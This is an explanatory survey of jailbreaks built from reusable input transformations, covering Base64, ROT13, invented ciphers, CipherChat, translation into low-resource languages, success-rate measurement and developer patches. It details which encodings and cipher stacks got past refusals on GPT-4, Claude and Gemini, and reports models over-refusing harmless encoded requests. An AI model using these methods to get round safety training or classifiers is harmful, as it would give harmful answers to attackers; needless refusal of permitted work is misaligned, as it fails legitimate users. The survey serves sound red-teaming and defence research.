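# Reusable Input Transformations as Jailbreaks, and How They Were Patched

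## What a reusable input transformation is

Developers train large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, including those for weapons recipes, help with fraud, and harassment. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks are tuned to one request and one model. Others use a reusable input transformation, a fixed procedure that rewrites any request into a form a model can still understand but may fail to refuse. For example, the procedure might put the request into a cipher, translate it into Zulu, or rephrase it in the past tense.

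### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it, in a stage called pretraining. They then show the model examples of good replies to copy (supervised fine-tuning), have people compare replies, and train the model towards the ones people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Refusal training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Training can't cover every wording of every harmful request, so it depends on the model generalizing from a few examples of each behaviour, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. The model usually declines paraphrases that its training never included, but input transformations are cases where this generalization fails.

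Some developers add classifiers outside the model. An input classifier is a separate model that checks the prompt, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one of each at Anthropic from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After every token (a word or a piece of one), their output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content written in code words that the prompt defined. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

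### The definition, and where it strains

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the modification as a function, and their framework is broad enough to take in every jailbreak that works through the prompt, even the degenerate one of sending P unchanged. A reusable input transformation is narrower. It is a function T from requests to prompts with these properties:

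- The model still understands T(x), well enough to act on the request x.
- T works for any x. The attacker fixes the procedure before choosing the request.
- Applying T costs almost nothing: a few lines of code, or one call to a translation service or a cheap model.

A harmless question shows what this looks like.

| Form | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | How do people bake bread? |
| Encoded (each letter shifted along the alphabet) | Krz gr shrsoh ednh euhdg? |
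| Translated | Comment fait-on du pain ? |
| Past tense | How did people bake bread? |

Only the encoded version is invertible, meaning that a reader can recover the original text exactly. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) makes the same distinction, because decrypting a text has one right result, while the quality of a translation is partly a matter of opinion. The French above might be translated back into English as "How do you make bread?", which no longer mentions baking. The past-tense version changes the meaning more, since a good answer could describe only clay ovens.

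The definition should require that an answer to T(x) can serve as an answer to x. It can't require that x be exactly recoverable from T(x), because that would exclude translation and tense changes, two of the most studied transformations. For those two, someone has to check that the answer to T(x) does answer x. Invertibility still matters because an attacker can chain invertible steps without losing any of the request.

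The first property also depends on the model, so a cipher that works as a transformation for one model may be unreadable to another. Maskey and colleagues asked several 2024 models to decrypt ordinary sentences and scored the results from 0 to 1. On a simple letter-shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19. On Bacon's cipher, which is easy to work by hand, no model scored above 0.07, which they attribute to the cipher's rarity in training text and the nearly eightfold increase in tokens it causes. A model must also understand what it is being asked to do, not just make out the words. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, requests in languages such as Zulu and Hmong. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed, Vicuna took translation to be the task and merely translated the request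 back into English.

### Other kinds of jailbreak

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism. Most transformations fall into the family it calls encoding and obfuscation, though the boundaries with neighbouring families are less clear than a taxonomy makes them look.

An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that a search program finds and the attacker appends to the request. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), describes the best-known search, which uses the model's gradients to list promising replacement tokens at each position in the suffix, tries some, keeps the best, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 250 steps with 512 candidates at each. Such a search takes too much computation for the suffix to count as a reusable transformation.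 A suffix that works on many requests is a harder case, because it can be reused without another search. It still differs from a transformation, which changes the request's own wording, because it leaves the request in plain view and adds text that means nothing to a human reader.

Role-play personas are harder to classify. The attacker tells the model to play a character without rules and pastes in the request. This takes little effort, works for any request, and is easy for the model to understand, so a persona has all three properties. The definition still excludes personas because they wrap a story around the request without rewriting it. The two methods also behaved differently when Wei and colleagues tested them on 32 harmful requests in spring 2023. A popular role-play prompt succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-4 and never against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained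 to refuse harmful role play. Putting the request and the answer into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude. Whatever Anthropic had done about personas gave little protection against an encoding.

Multi-turn persuasion is easier to distinguish from a reusable input transformation. It spreads the request over a conversation in which each message responds to the model's last reply, so it can't be written as a function of x alone.

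In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) describe a method that scrambles some of a prompt's letters and capitalizes others at random, sends the result, and repeats with new random changes until one version works. The changes are easy to make, leave the text readable, and can be applied to any request. When they re-sent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time, and they attribute the method's success to the variety of the inputs rather than to any particular alteration. The method is probably best described as drawing at random from a family of weak transformations.

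### Why refusal fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, one of which they call *competing objectives*. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Their example is an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless, and refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 answered 22% of the 32 requests with this instruction, and 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreement. Personas work in a similar way.

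The other cause is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so the model can work with some kinds of text in which it was never trained to refuse. GPT-4 learned Base64 from its pretraining text, but its refusal training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64. It could therefore read and act on an encoded request that it would have refused in plain text.

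Most transformations look like cases of mismatched generalization, because they change only the form of the text and add nothing that pushes the model to comply, such as a plea or a character to play. This explanation also predicts that a model can become more vulnerable as it becomes more capable, and the 2023 results support that. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear or off-topic replies to 91% of the Base64 prompts and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read the prompts and gave harmful answers to 34%.

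The fit is not perfect, even for Base64. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4, against 3% for plain requests; the 34% came from asking for an encoded answer as well. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written in its answer helps determine whether it refuses, and the cheerful opening exploits the same effect. Tense is a worse fit, since the past tense is ordinary English and every model has been trained on it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests phrased as hypothetical or future events than as past ones, which would be a gap in coverage, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which is closer to a mistake of judgement.

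Outsiders cannot see what went into the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two hypotheses together as a prominent possible explanation for something insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the explanation and gives a reason for it, which is that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. Mismatched generalization is the best working explanation for most transformations, but nobody has shown the mechanism inside a commercial model.

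### What a success rate counts

Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate, or ASR. Take m harmful requests, apply T to each, collect the answers, and have a judge J (a person, a rule or another model) mark each answer 1 if the jailbreak succeeded and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (1/m) · Σᵢ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the original request and yᵢ the model's answer to T(xᵢ). Despite its name, the rate is a share of requests and not of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress. The difference matters as soon as the attacker gets more than one try. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail and then succeed. Under best-of-n counting, a request counts as jailbroken if at least one of n attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

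1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this comes to about 88%, so an unchanged attack that fails nine times in ten will usually succeed at least once in 20 tries.

The formula holds for a single request. Across a set of requests p varies, and using the average p can greatly overestimate the success rate. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average p is 0.1 and the formula predicts 88% success within twenty attempts, but the actual rate is still 10%. Real data fall between this extreme and a uniform p. In 2024, the past-tense rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o at one attempt and on 88% within twenty. If every request had had p = 0.57, twenty attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them. An 88% success rate can therefore come from repeating a weak attack, or from a strong attack that rarely works on some requests.

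Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after n attempts then shrinks roughly as n^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a p close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly scrambling the text did worse than a rival method at one attempt but better at fifteen. Hughes and colleagues had already fitted a power law to such curves, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that they follow one cleanly.

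Best-of-n suits an attacker who needs only one successful answer and can recognize it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also analyzes a stricter rule that counts a request as a success only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.9, the success rate over twenty attempts is practically 100% under best-of-n and 12% under the stricter rule.

A published success rate therefore means little without n, the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one method scored 89% and a suffix search scored 31% on the same model, because the first score was the best of 392 tries and the second came from a single try. They also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, fifty times each at a setting that makes the output very random, and got a best-of-50 success rate of 83%. A transformation's best-of-50 rate should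 be higher than the rate for the plain request sent fifty times.

An attack's success rate also means little unless we know how the answers were judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same translation attack at 96.0% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless answers, then over 100 independent attempts per request it will count about 87% of requests as successes, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

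The request set can also mislead. Chu and colleagues had published those 160 requests as violations of providers' policies, but the set includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the set when first asked plainly, which is hard to call a safety failure.

### Breadth, duration and relatives

Even a carefully measured success rate describes only one transformation on one model at one time. It doesn't show how many other models the transformation works on. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on the vast majority of queries in a domain, so a jailbreak can be universal on one model and useless on every other. Determining how long a transformation kept working requires re-testing the same procedure on successor models.

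Whether the fix also stopped related transformations is the hardest of these to establish. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests in one letter-shift cipher may have taught it that harmful requests can be encoded, or only to refuse text in that cipher. In either case, the model would refuse requests in that cipher, and the published success rate would drop to zero. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the model on held-out variants, which are forms of the attack that the developer kept out of the training data.

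## Ciphers and standard encodings

The simplest reusable transformations use a fixed rule to replace the characters of a request with other characters. Most of these rules are decades or centuries old, and free websites can apply them in a second.

| Encoding | Rule | "Feed the cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | Write every three bytes of data as four characters from a set of 64 | RmVlZCB0aGUgY2F0 |
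| ROT13 | Move each letter 13 places along the alphabet | Srrq gur png |
| Caesar shift of 3 | Move each letter 3 places along | Ihhg wkh fdw |
| Morse code | Write each letter as dots and dashes | ..-. . . -.. / - .... . / -.-. .- - |
| ASCII codes | Write each character as its number in a standard computer table | 70 101 101 100 32 116 104 101 32 99 97 116 |
| Leetspeak | Swap some letters for digits that resemble them | F33d 7h3 c47 |

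None of these ciphers and encodings is secure. Base64 carries binary data, such as email attachments, through systems built for text. People mostly use ROT13, a Caesar shift of 13, to hide spoilers and punchlines. A program can reverse all of them exactly, except that Morse code drops capitalization and leetspeak is sometimes ambiguous, since a 1 may stand for an I or an L.

### Why a model can read some of them

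Web pages give a model plenty of chances to learn these codes during pretraining, including tutorials that print encoded text beside the original. If models learn codes this way, they should read common ones better than rare ones, and they do. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, found that GPT-4 could hold a conversation in a Caesar shift but not in a cipher they made by shuffling the alphabet at random, even after more than ten examples. (Researchers had taught stronger models such alphabets within the prompt by 2024, so familiarity helps but isn't essential.)

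Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested how well GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash could decode harmless text in ten ciphers. The two models decoded 45% of items in well-known codes, 25% in less common ones and 16% in ciphers the researchers had devised. Their success rate was highest for Base64, at 61%. Half of the items were strings of random characters, and the models did much worse on those than on real sentences. A program that applied the rule mechanically would do equally well on both, so the models were probably guessing some of the words from context.

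### Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak in 2023

Wei and colleagues tried several encodings on the same 32 requests, including the Base64 attack that succeeded on about a third of requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They labelled each reply by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear. Unclear replies were off topic or showed that the model hadn't understood.

| Transformation | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: harmful | Claude v1.3: unclear |
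| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, request and answer | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| Base64, request only | 9% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64, answer only | 6% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

With 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points. Leetspeak's 9% on GPT-4 means it worked on three requests, compared with one in plain text, which is very weak evidence that it helped. Only encoding both the request and the response in Base64 clearly worked on both models. Encoding only the request never worked on Claude.

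ROT13 looks weak in the table mostly because the models couldn't follow it. GPT-4 gave a clear reply to only 12 of the 32 ROT13 prompts, and five of those replies were harmful, a slightly higher proportion than for Base64. Wei and colleagues warned that a later model might follow ROT13 reliably and so be more vulnerable to the attack than GPT-4 was.

Base64 was more effective when combined with other techniques. With instructions to open agreeably and avoid the usual phrases of refusal, it succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% to Claude. With further constraints on style and format, the rates were 94% and 81%. This last combination did about as well on 317 other requests that both models had refused in plain text. Encodings were also easy to find. When asked to devise an obfuscation, Claude produced Base64 and GPT-4 produced leetspeak in Spanish.

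### CipherChat, and a cipher that wasn't one

Later in 2023, Yuan and colleagues built a more elaborate attack called CipherChat. The attacker first tells the model that it is an expert in some cipher, explains how the cipher works, and gives three encoded examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The attacker then sends the encoded request, the model replies in the cipher, and an ordinary program decodes the reply.

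The tests covered the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and it agreed with human reviewers 96% of the time on the requests about crime. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no sensible replies in Morse code or the Caesar shift, and gave them about half the time in ASCII codes. GPT-4 replied sensibly to 86% of sampled requests in Morse, 94% in Caesar and 100% in ASCII. It was also much less safe, giving harmful answers in ASCII 72% of the time, averaged over the categories, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

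They then tested SelfCipher, which uses no cipher. The request, examples and answer are all in ordinary language, but the instructions falsely describe the conversation as being in code. On English requests about crime, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 70.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues report that SelfCipher beat the real ciphers in almost all cases, but their results for crime are more mixed. SelfCipher came first for GPT-4 in Chinese and, by one point, for GPT-3.5 Turbo in English. A real encoding beat it in the other two combinations of model and language.

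Still, a fake cipher that does about as well as real ones is awkward for anyone who thinks that the encoding caused the failure. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up one at a time, and those results help to separate the causes. These are GPT-4's rates of harmful answers to the English requests about crime:

| Set-up | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
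| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Without the instructions | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| With harmless examples in place of harmful ones | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

SelfCipher depends on both its harmful examples and its instructions to use a cipher. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that the conversation would be in English, its success rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. They suggest that models have their own "secret cipher", which the instructions evoke. A simpler explanation is that the model was following a fictional premise and copying the examples. SelfCipher leaves the request unchanged, so it belongs with role-play personas rather than input transformations.

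With the real ciphers, encoding had an effect of its own. Without the instructions, harmful examples in plain English achieved almost nothing, while the same examples in Morse, Caesar or ASCII still worked more than half the time. With harmless examples, ASCII fell to 2%, although GPT-4 read it better than any other cipher, and only Morse and Caesar kept a good part of their effect. CipherChat's headline rates therefore measure the combined effect of encoding and harmful examples.

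Claude 2, Anthropic's mid-2023 model, is an exception. It gave sensible replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts and none of its replies were harmful, so a model could already read an encoding well without becoming unsafe when prompted in it.

### Invented ciphers

If developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in well-known codes, an attacker might do better with a new one. Handa and colleagues tested this on four models from 2024 with 50 harmful requests, each with a sentence nudging the model towards a specific answer. Their most successful single cipher swaps some words for unrelated ones and supplies a list for swapping them back. Another replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid. They present the grid as new, though it closely resembles the Polybius square, which is more than two thousand years old.

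| Transformation | GPT-4o: decoded | GPT-4o: harmful | Gemini 1.5 Flash: decoded | Gemini 1.5 Flash: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | 100% | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 24% | 92% | 48% |
| Letter grid | 42% | 36% | 0% | 10% |
| Word substitution | 98% | 40% | 92% | 66% |

GPT-4o read Base64 and the invented word-substitution cipher almost equally well, but the cipher got past its refusals four times as often. This is good evidence that refusal training can cover a familiar code and miss an unfamiliar one that is about as easy to read. The gap was much smaller on Gemini, which answered nearly half of the Base64 requests even with Google's safety filter at its strictest setting.

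Results on the open models show why a control matters. On Llama 3.1 70B, the nudging sentence succeeded 48% of the time without any cipher, and Base64 succeeded 44% of the time, so Base64 probably wasn't what broke Llama's refusals.

### The capability floor

A model that can't decode a request can't follow it. This sets a floor: below a certain level of ability, an encoding protects the model from the request it hides. Roughly, if a model decodes a share *d* of the requests and answers a share *c* of those it decodes, then

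ASR ≈ *d* × *c*

A low success rate can therefore come from either factor. ROT13 failed on Gemini 1.5 Flash because *d* was zero. Base64 mostly failed on GPT-4o even though *d* was 100%, so its low success rate reflects refusal. A table of success rates alone doesn't show this difference.

Stacking ciphers can strengthen an attack if the model can still decode the text. When Handa and colleagues added a second cipher on top of the word substitution, the best result on GPT-4o rose from 40% to 78%. On Gemini, which could hardly decode any of the doubled versions, the best result fell from 66% to 32%.

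The formula doesn't fit every result. Llama 3.1 70B decoded none of the ROT13 requests in full, yet Handa and colleagues scored 28% of its answers as harmful. They point out that a model may recover enough words to guess the rest. Their judge also labeled answers only as safe or unsafe, so some of the answers scored as harmful may have been objectionable but mostly unrelated to the request.

Smaller open models often can't decode even standard encodings. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried ROT13 and Base64 on three models from 2024. None could decode ROT13, and only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could decode Base64; Llama 3.1 8B couldn't. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards specific and relevant harmful content, the two Qwen models' answers averaged 0.14 and 0.11 for Base64 requests and 0.09 and 0.10 for plain English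 requests, so Base64 gained the attacker very little.

Whether a model can read an encoding depends on the model's size as well as on the cipher. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that none of the four open models they tested could read Base64. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and included the smaller Qwen2.5. Commercial models quickly got better at decoding, much as Wei and colleagues had feared. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to most ROT13 prompts in 2023, and a year later GPT-4o decoded 98% of them.

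A classifier that can't read Base64 can't tell a harmful Base64 request from a harmless one, and developers often build classifiers on small models to reduce costs. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) examined the models underlying two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Those models recovered none of the Base64 texts and at most 2% of the ROT13 texts. According to the paper, however, its decoding test was too unreliable on many of the encodings for a score of zero to prove that a model decoded nothing.

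### How developers responded

Wei and colleagues sent their preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing in July 2023, and both companies acknowledged them. The researchers also withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks while the companies worked on the problem. The acknowledgements don't establish that either company patched the attacks, and the evidence that developers later trained against particular encodings comes largely from how later models behaved.

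Handa and colleagues believe that developers had added the common ciphers to safety training, because the models decoded them well but refused more often than earlier studies had reported. This is plausible for Base64 on OpenAI's models, where the jailbreak success rate was 34% on GPT-4 in 2023 and 10% on GPT-4o in 2024. But between the same two studies, ROT13 went from 16% to 24% and leetspeak from 9% to 24%. The studies used different requests, prompts and judges, so none of these comparisons is a proper re-test. If OpenAI did patch Base64, the patch doesn't seem to have covered ROT13 or leetspeak, which the 2023 paper had also tested.

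The newest result concerns a filter rather than refusal training. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that neither plain Base64 nor plain ROT13 ever got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in late 2025. The two encodings are therefore poor attacks on a system with those classifiers, but the result doesn't show how the model would respond without them.

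### Refusing to decode, or decoding and then judging

A developer can make an encoded attack fail by having the model refuse encoded text, or by having it decode the text and respond as it would to the same request in plain English. Both methods lower the attack success rate, but the first also blocks legitimate users who work with encoded text.

Maskey and colleagues tried to tell them apart by asking models only to decrypt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99% of harmless Caesar-shifted texts but only 64% of harmful instructions in the same cipher. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 76%. Claude evidently decoded enough of the harmful texts to refuse some of them, which suggests that its refusal training extended to the cipher. Maskey and colleagues count the lower rate on harmful texts as over-refusal, since decrypting a message isn't the same as doing what it asks. That is probably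 the right view for a moderator who wants to know what a suspicious post means.

They also added outside defences to GPT-4o. One was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It cut exact decryption of harmless Caesar texts from 90% to 10%, and of harmful instructions from 76% to 6%, but it did not block Morse code. Because the filter judges text by its appearance, it also blocks harmless uses of the cipher. Checking the finished answer was far more selective. With Llama Guard checking GPT-4o's output, the model still decoded 91% of the harmless Caesar texts but only 7% of the harmful instructions. This leaves the cipher usable for puzzles, though it still hinders moderators who need to decode harmful text.

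In a harder test of judgement, Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, for example by asking how to neutralize a poison, and then encoded them. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, with the word substitution, where the judge marked 16% as wrongly flagged. A 2025 version of the paper reports rates of up to 40% on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, according to Zhang and colleagues.

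Of eleven papers on input transformations that Zhang and colleagues read, only Handa's reported how often models refused harmless requests in encoded form. In their own tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful plain-text requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar themes. When they replaced some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets and said so in the prompt, it refused 99% of both. (They count a reply that only repeats the request as a refusal, and such a reply doesn't help the user either.) An attack benchmark that tested only the harmful requests would have recorded near-perfect safety and missed the refusals of harmless ones.

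Much of that came from the announcement alone. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama that a request was encoded but left the text in plain English, it refused 83% of the harmless requests. The announcement made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 7B, which refused 11% without it and 12% with it. In 2023, by contrast, falsely telling GPT-4 that the conversation was in cipher had helped make it answer harmful requests.

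## Translation into low-resource languages

Refusal training can fail to cover translated requests, much as it fails to cover encoded ones. Unlike Base64 text, though, a translation is an ordinary message to anyone who speaks the language.

A low-resource language is one with little text for a model to learn from. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The number of speakers doesn't affect the classification, so Bengali is low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, instead put Bengali in the middle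 group and Arabic and Hindi in the top one. Because the groupings differ between papers, results for single languages are easier to compare than results for groups.

Safety data is even scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages.

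A model can understand a language well before it learns to refuse in it. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, put Zulu at 0.0011% of Common Crawl. At that share, a training set of ten trillion tokens would still contain about 110 million tokens of Zulu, and the model can also draw on what it has learned in other languages. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, perhaps none of them in Zulu. Yong and colleagues see this as a case of mismatched generalization.

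### Twelve languages against GPT-4

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful English instructions, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and labelled each answer by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear.

| Language | Their grouping | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
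| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zulu | Low | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | Low | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | Low | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Thai | Medium | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Hindi | High | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Arabic | High | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| Mandarin | High | 3% | 96% | 1% |
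| Italian | High | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| English | None needed | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that were jailbroken in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The equivalent figures were 22% for the medium-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones. If the four low-resource languages had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been 84%, which is close to the actual figure, so a request that failed in one language often worked in another.

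Yong and colleagues conclude that translation matches or beats the best jailbreaks of the time. They compare it with AIM, a popular prompt that tells the model to play an amoral adviser, which succeeded on 56% of the same requests. But they gave translation four attempts at each request and AIM only one. Zulu alone did slightly worse than AIM, and AIM's answers were more detailed. Translation was simpler, since it needed no jailbreak prompt, and it cost two cents per thousand characters.

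Base64 succeeded on 0.2% of these requests, far below the rate Wei and colleagues had found that spring on a different set. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against Base64, but any such protection did not extend to requests translated into Zulu.

Hmong was a weaker attack than Zulu because GPT-4 often couldn't follow it, another example of the capability floor. GPT-4 replied clearly to only a third of the Hmong requests, but 86% of those clear replies were harmful, a higher proportion than for Zulu. In unclear replies, GPT-4 repeated itself, explained a word from the request without doing what it asked, took "script" to mean a play, or just translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues didn't establish how much of this came from bad machine translation and how much from GPT-4's weakness in the language.

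The researchers shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing. They then described the method in full, reasoning that anyone with a translation service could find it. There appears to be no public record of a specific fix.

### Accidental and deliberate use

Deng and colleagues treated the same weakness as two problems. In the accidental case, people ask in their own language and get a harmful answer without trying to get around anything. In the deliberate case, an attacker combines a translated request with a jailbreak prompt. To test both, they had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, which gave them a test set called MultiJail. For the deliberate case they put AIM, in English, in front of each request. These are the rates of unsafe answers from the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4:

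| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, request only | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, request only | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| ChatGPT, with AIM | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

They summarize the first two rows by saying that low-resource languages are about three times as likely as high-resource ones to produce harmful content. For ChatGPT, this ratio depends heavily on Bengali, which had a harmful rate of 28.3%. The rate was 8.6% for Javanese and 7.9% for Swahili, the same as for Vietnamese, a high-resource language. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-4, where all three low-resource languages had higher rates than any of the other six.

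Both papers used the same version of GPT-4, and their results broadly agree for the languages they share. The success rate was 13% in both for Bengali, 4% and 3% for Arabic, and 10% and 5% for Thai, the largest disagreement. Yong and colleagues reported a much higher overall success rate because they tested Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which Deng and colleagues didn't, and because they combined results across languages. Deng and colleagues also calculated that an attacker who tried all nine languages without AIM would have succeeded on 45% of requests to ChatGPT and 27% of requests to GPT-4.

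With AIM, the language mattered much less. Deng and colleagues suppose that the persona dominates the model's decision. When they translated AIM as well, ChatGPT's average fell from 81% to 59%, with the biggest drop in low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT could no longer follow the instructions properly.

### Why a developer can't block a language

A developer can treat Base64 with suspicion because few people need to chat in it, but a filter that blocked Bengali would shut out hundreds of millions of people to stop a few attackers. Yong and colleagues put the speakers of all low-resource languages at about 1.2 billion. Detecting machine translation would not help much either, because many honest people use translation software and attackers could use human translations instead. Deng and colleagues found that machine-translated requests produced unsafe answers 11.2% of the time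 and human-translated requests 10.2%.

Blocking only the languages that few people use with the model would often affect those with the fewest alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers, with full evaluation for the most important and a minimum safety floor for low-resource ones. It adds that jailbreak testing should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, since an attacker can pick any language, however few people speak it.

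People seek help in low-resource languages, unlike in ciphers, so gaps in refusal also harm users who aren't attacking the model. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about self-harm, which ChatGPT handled safely in English and Chinese but not in Thai or Swahili. Someone who asks that question in Swahili may be in danger and gets a worse response than an English speaker would.

A model has to recognize harm in Swahili about as well as it does in English. Refusing more often in Swahili doesn't solve the problem if the extra refusals fall on harmless questions. A low rate of unsafe answers can also mislead. Llama 2's chat model averaged 2.8% unsafe answers across the nine languages, but another 22.5% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and it tended to reply in English whatever language the user wrote in.

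### Teaching refusal in more languages

To fix this, Deng and colleagues tried safety training in the missing languages. They had ChatGPT generate 50 pairs of requests and answers in English, 30% unsafe and 70% general, and translate them into the nine languages. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs through OpenAI's public service. The unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% without AIM, and from 80.9% to 60.0% with it.

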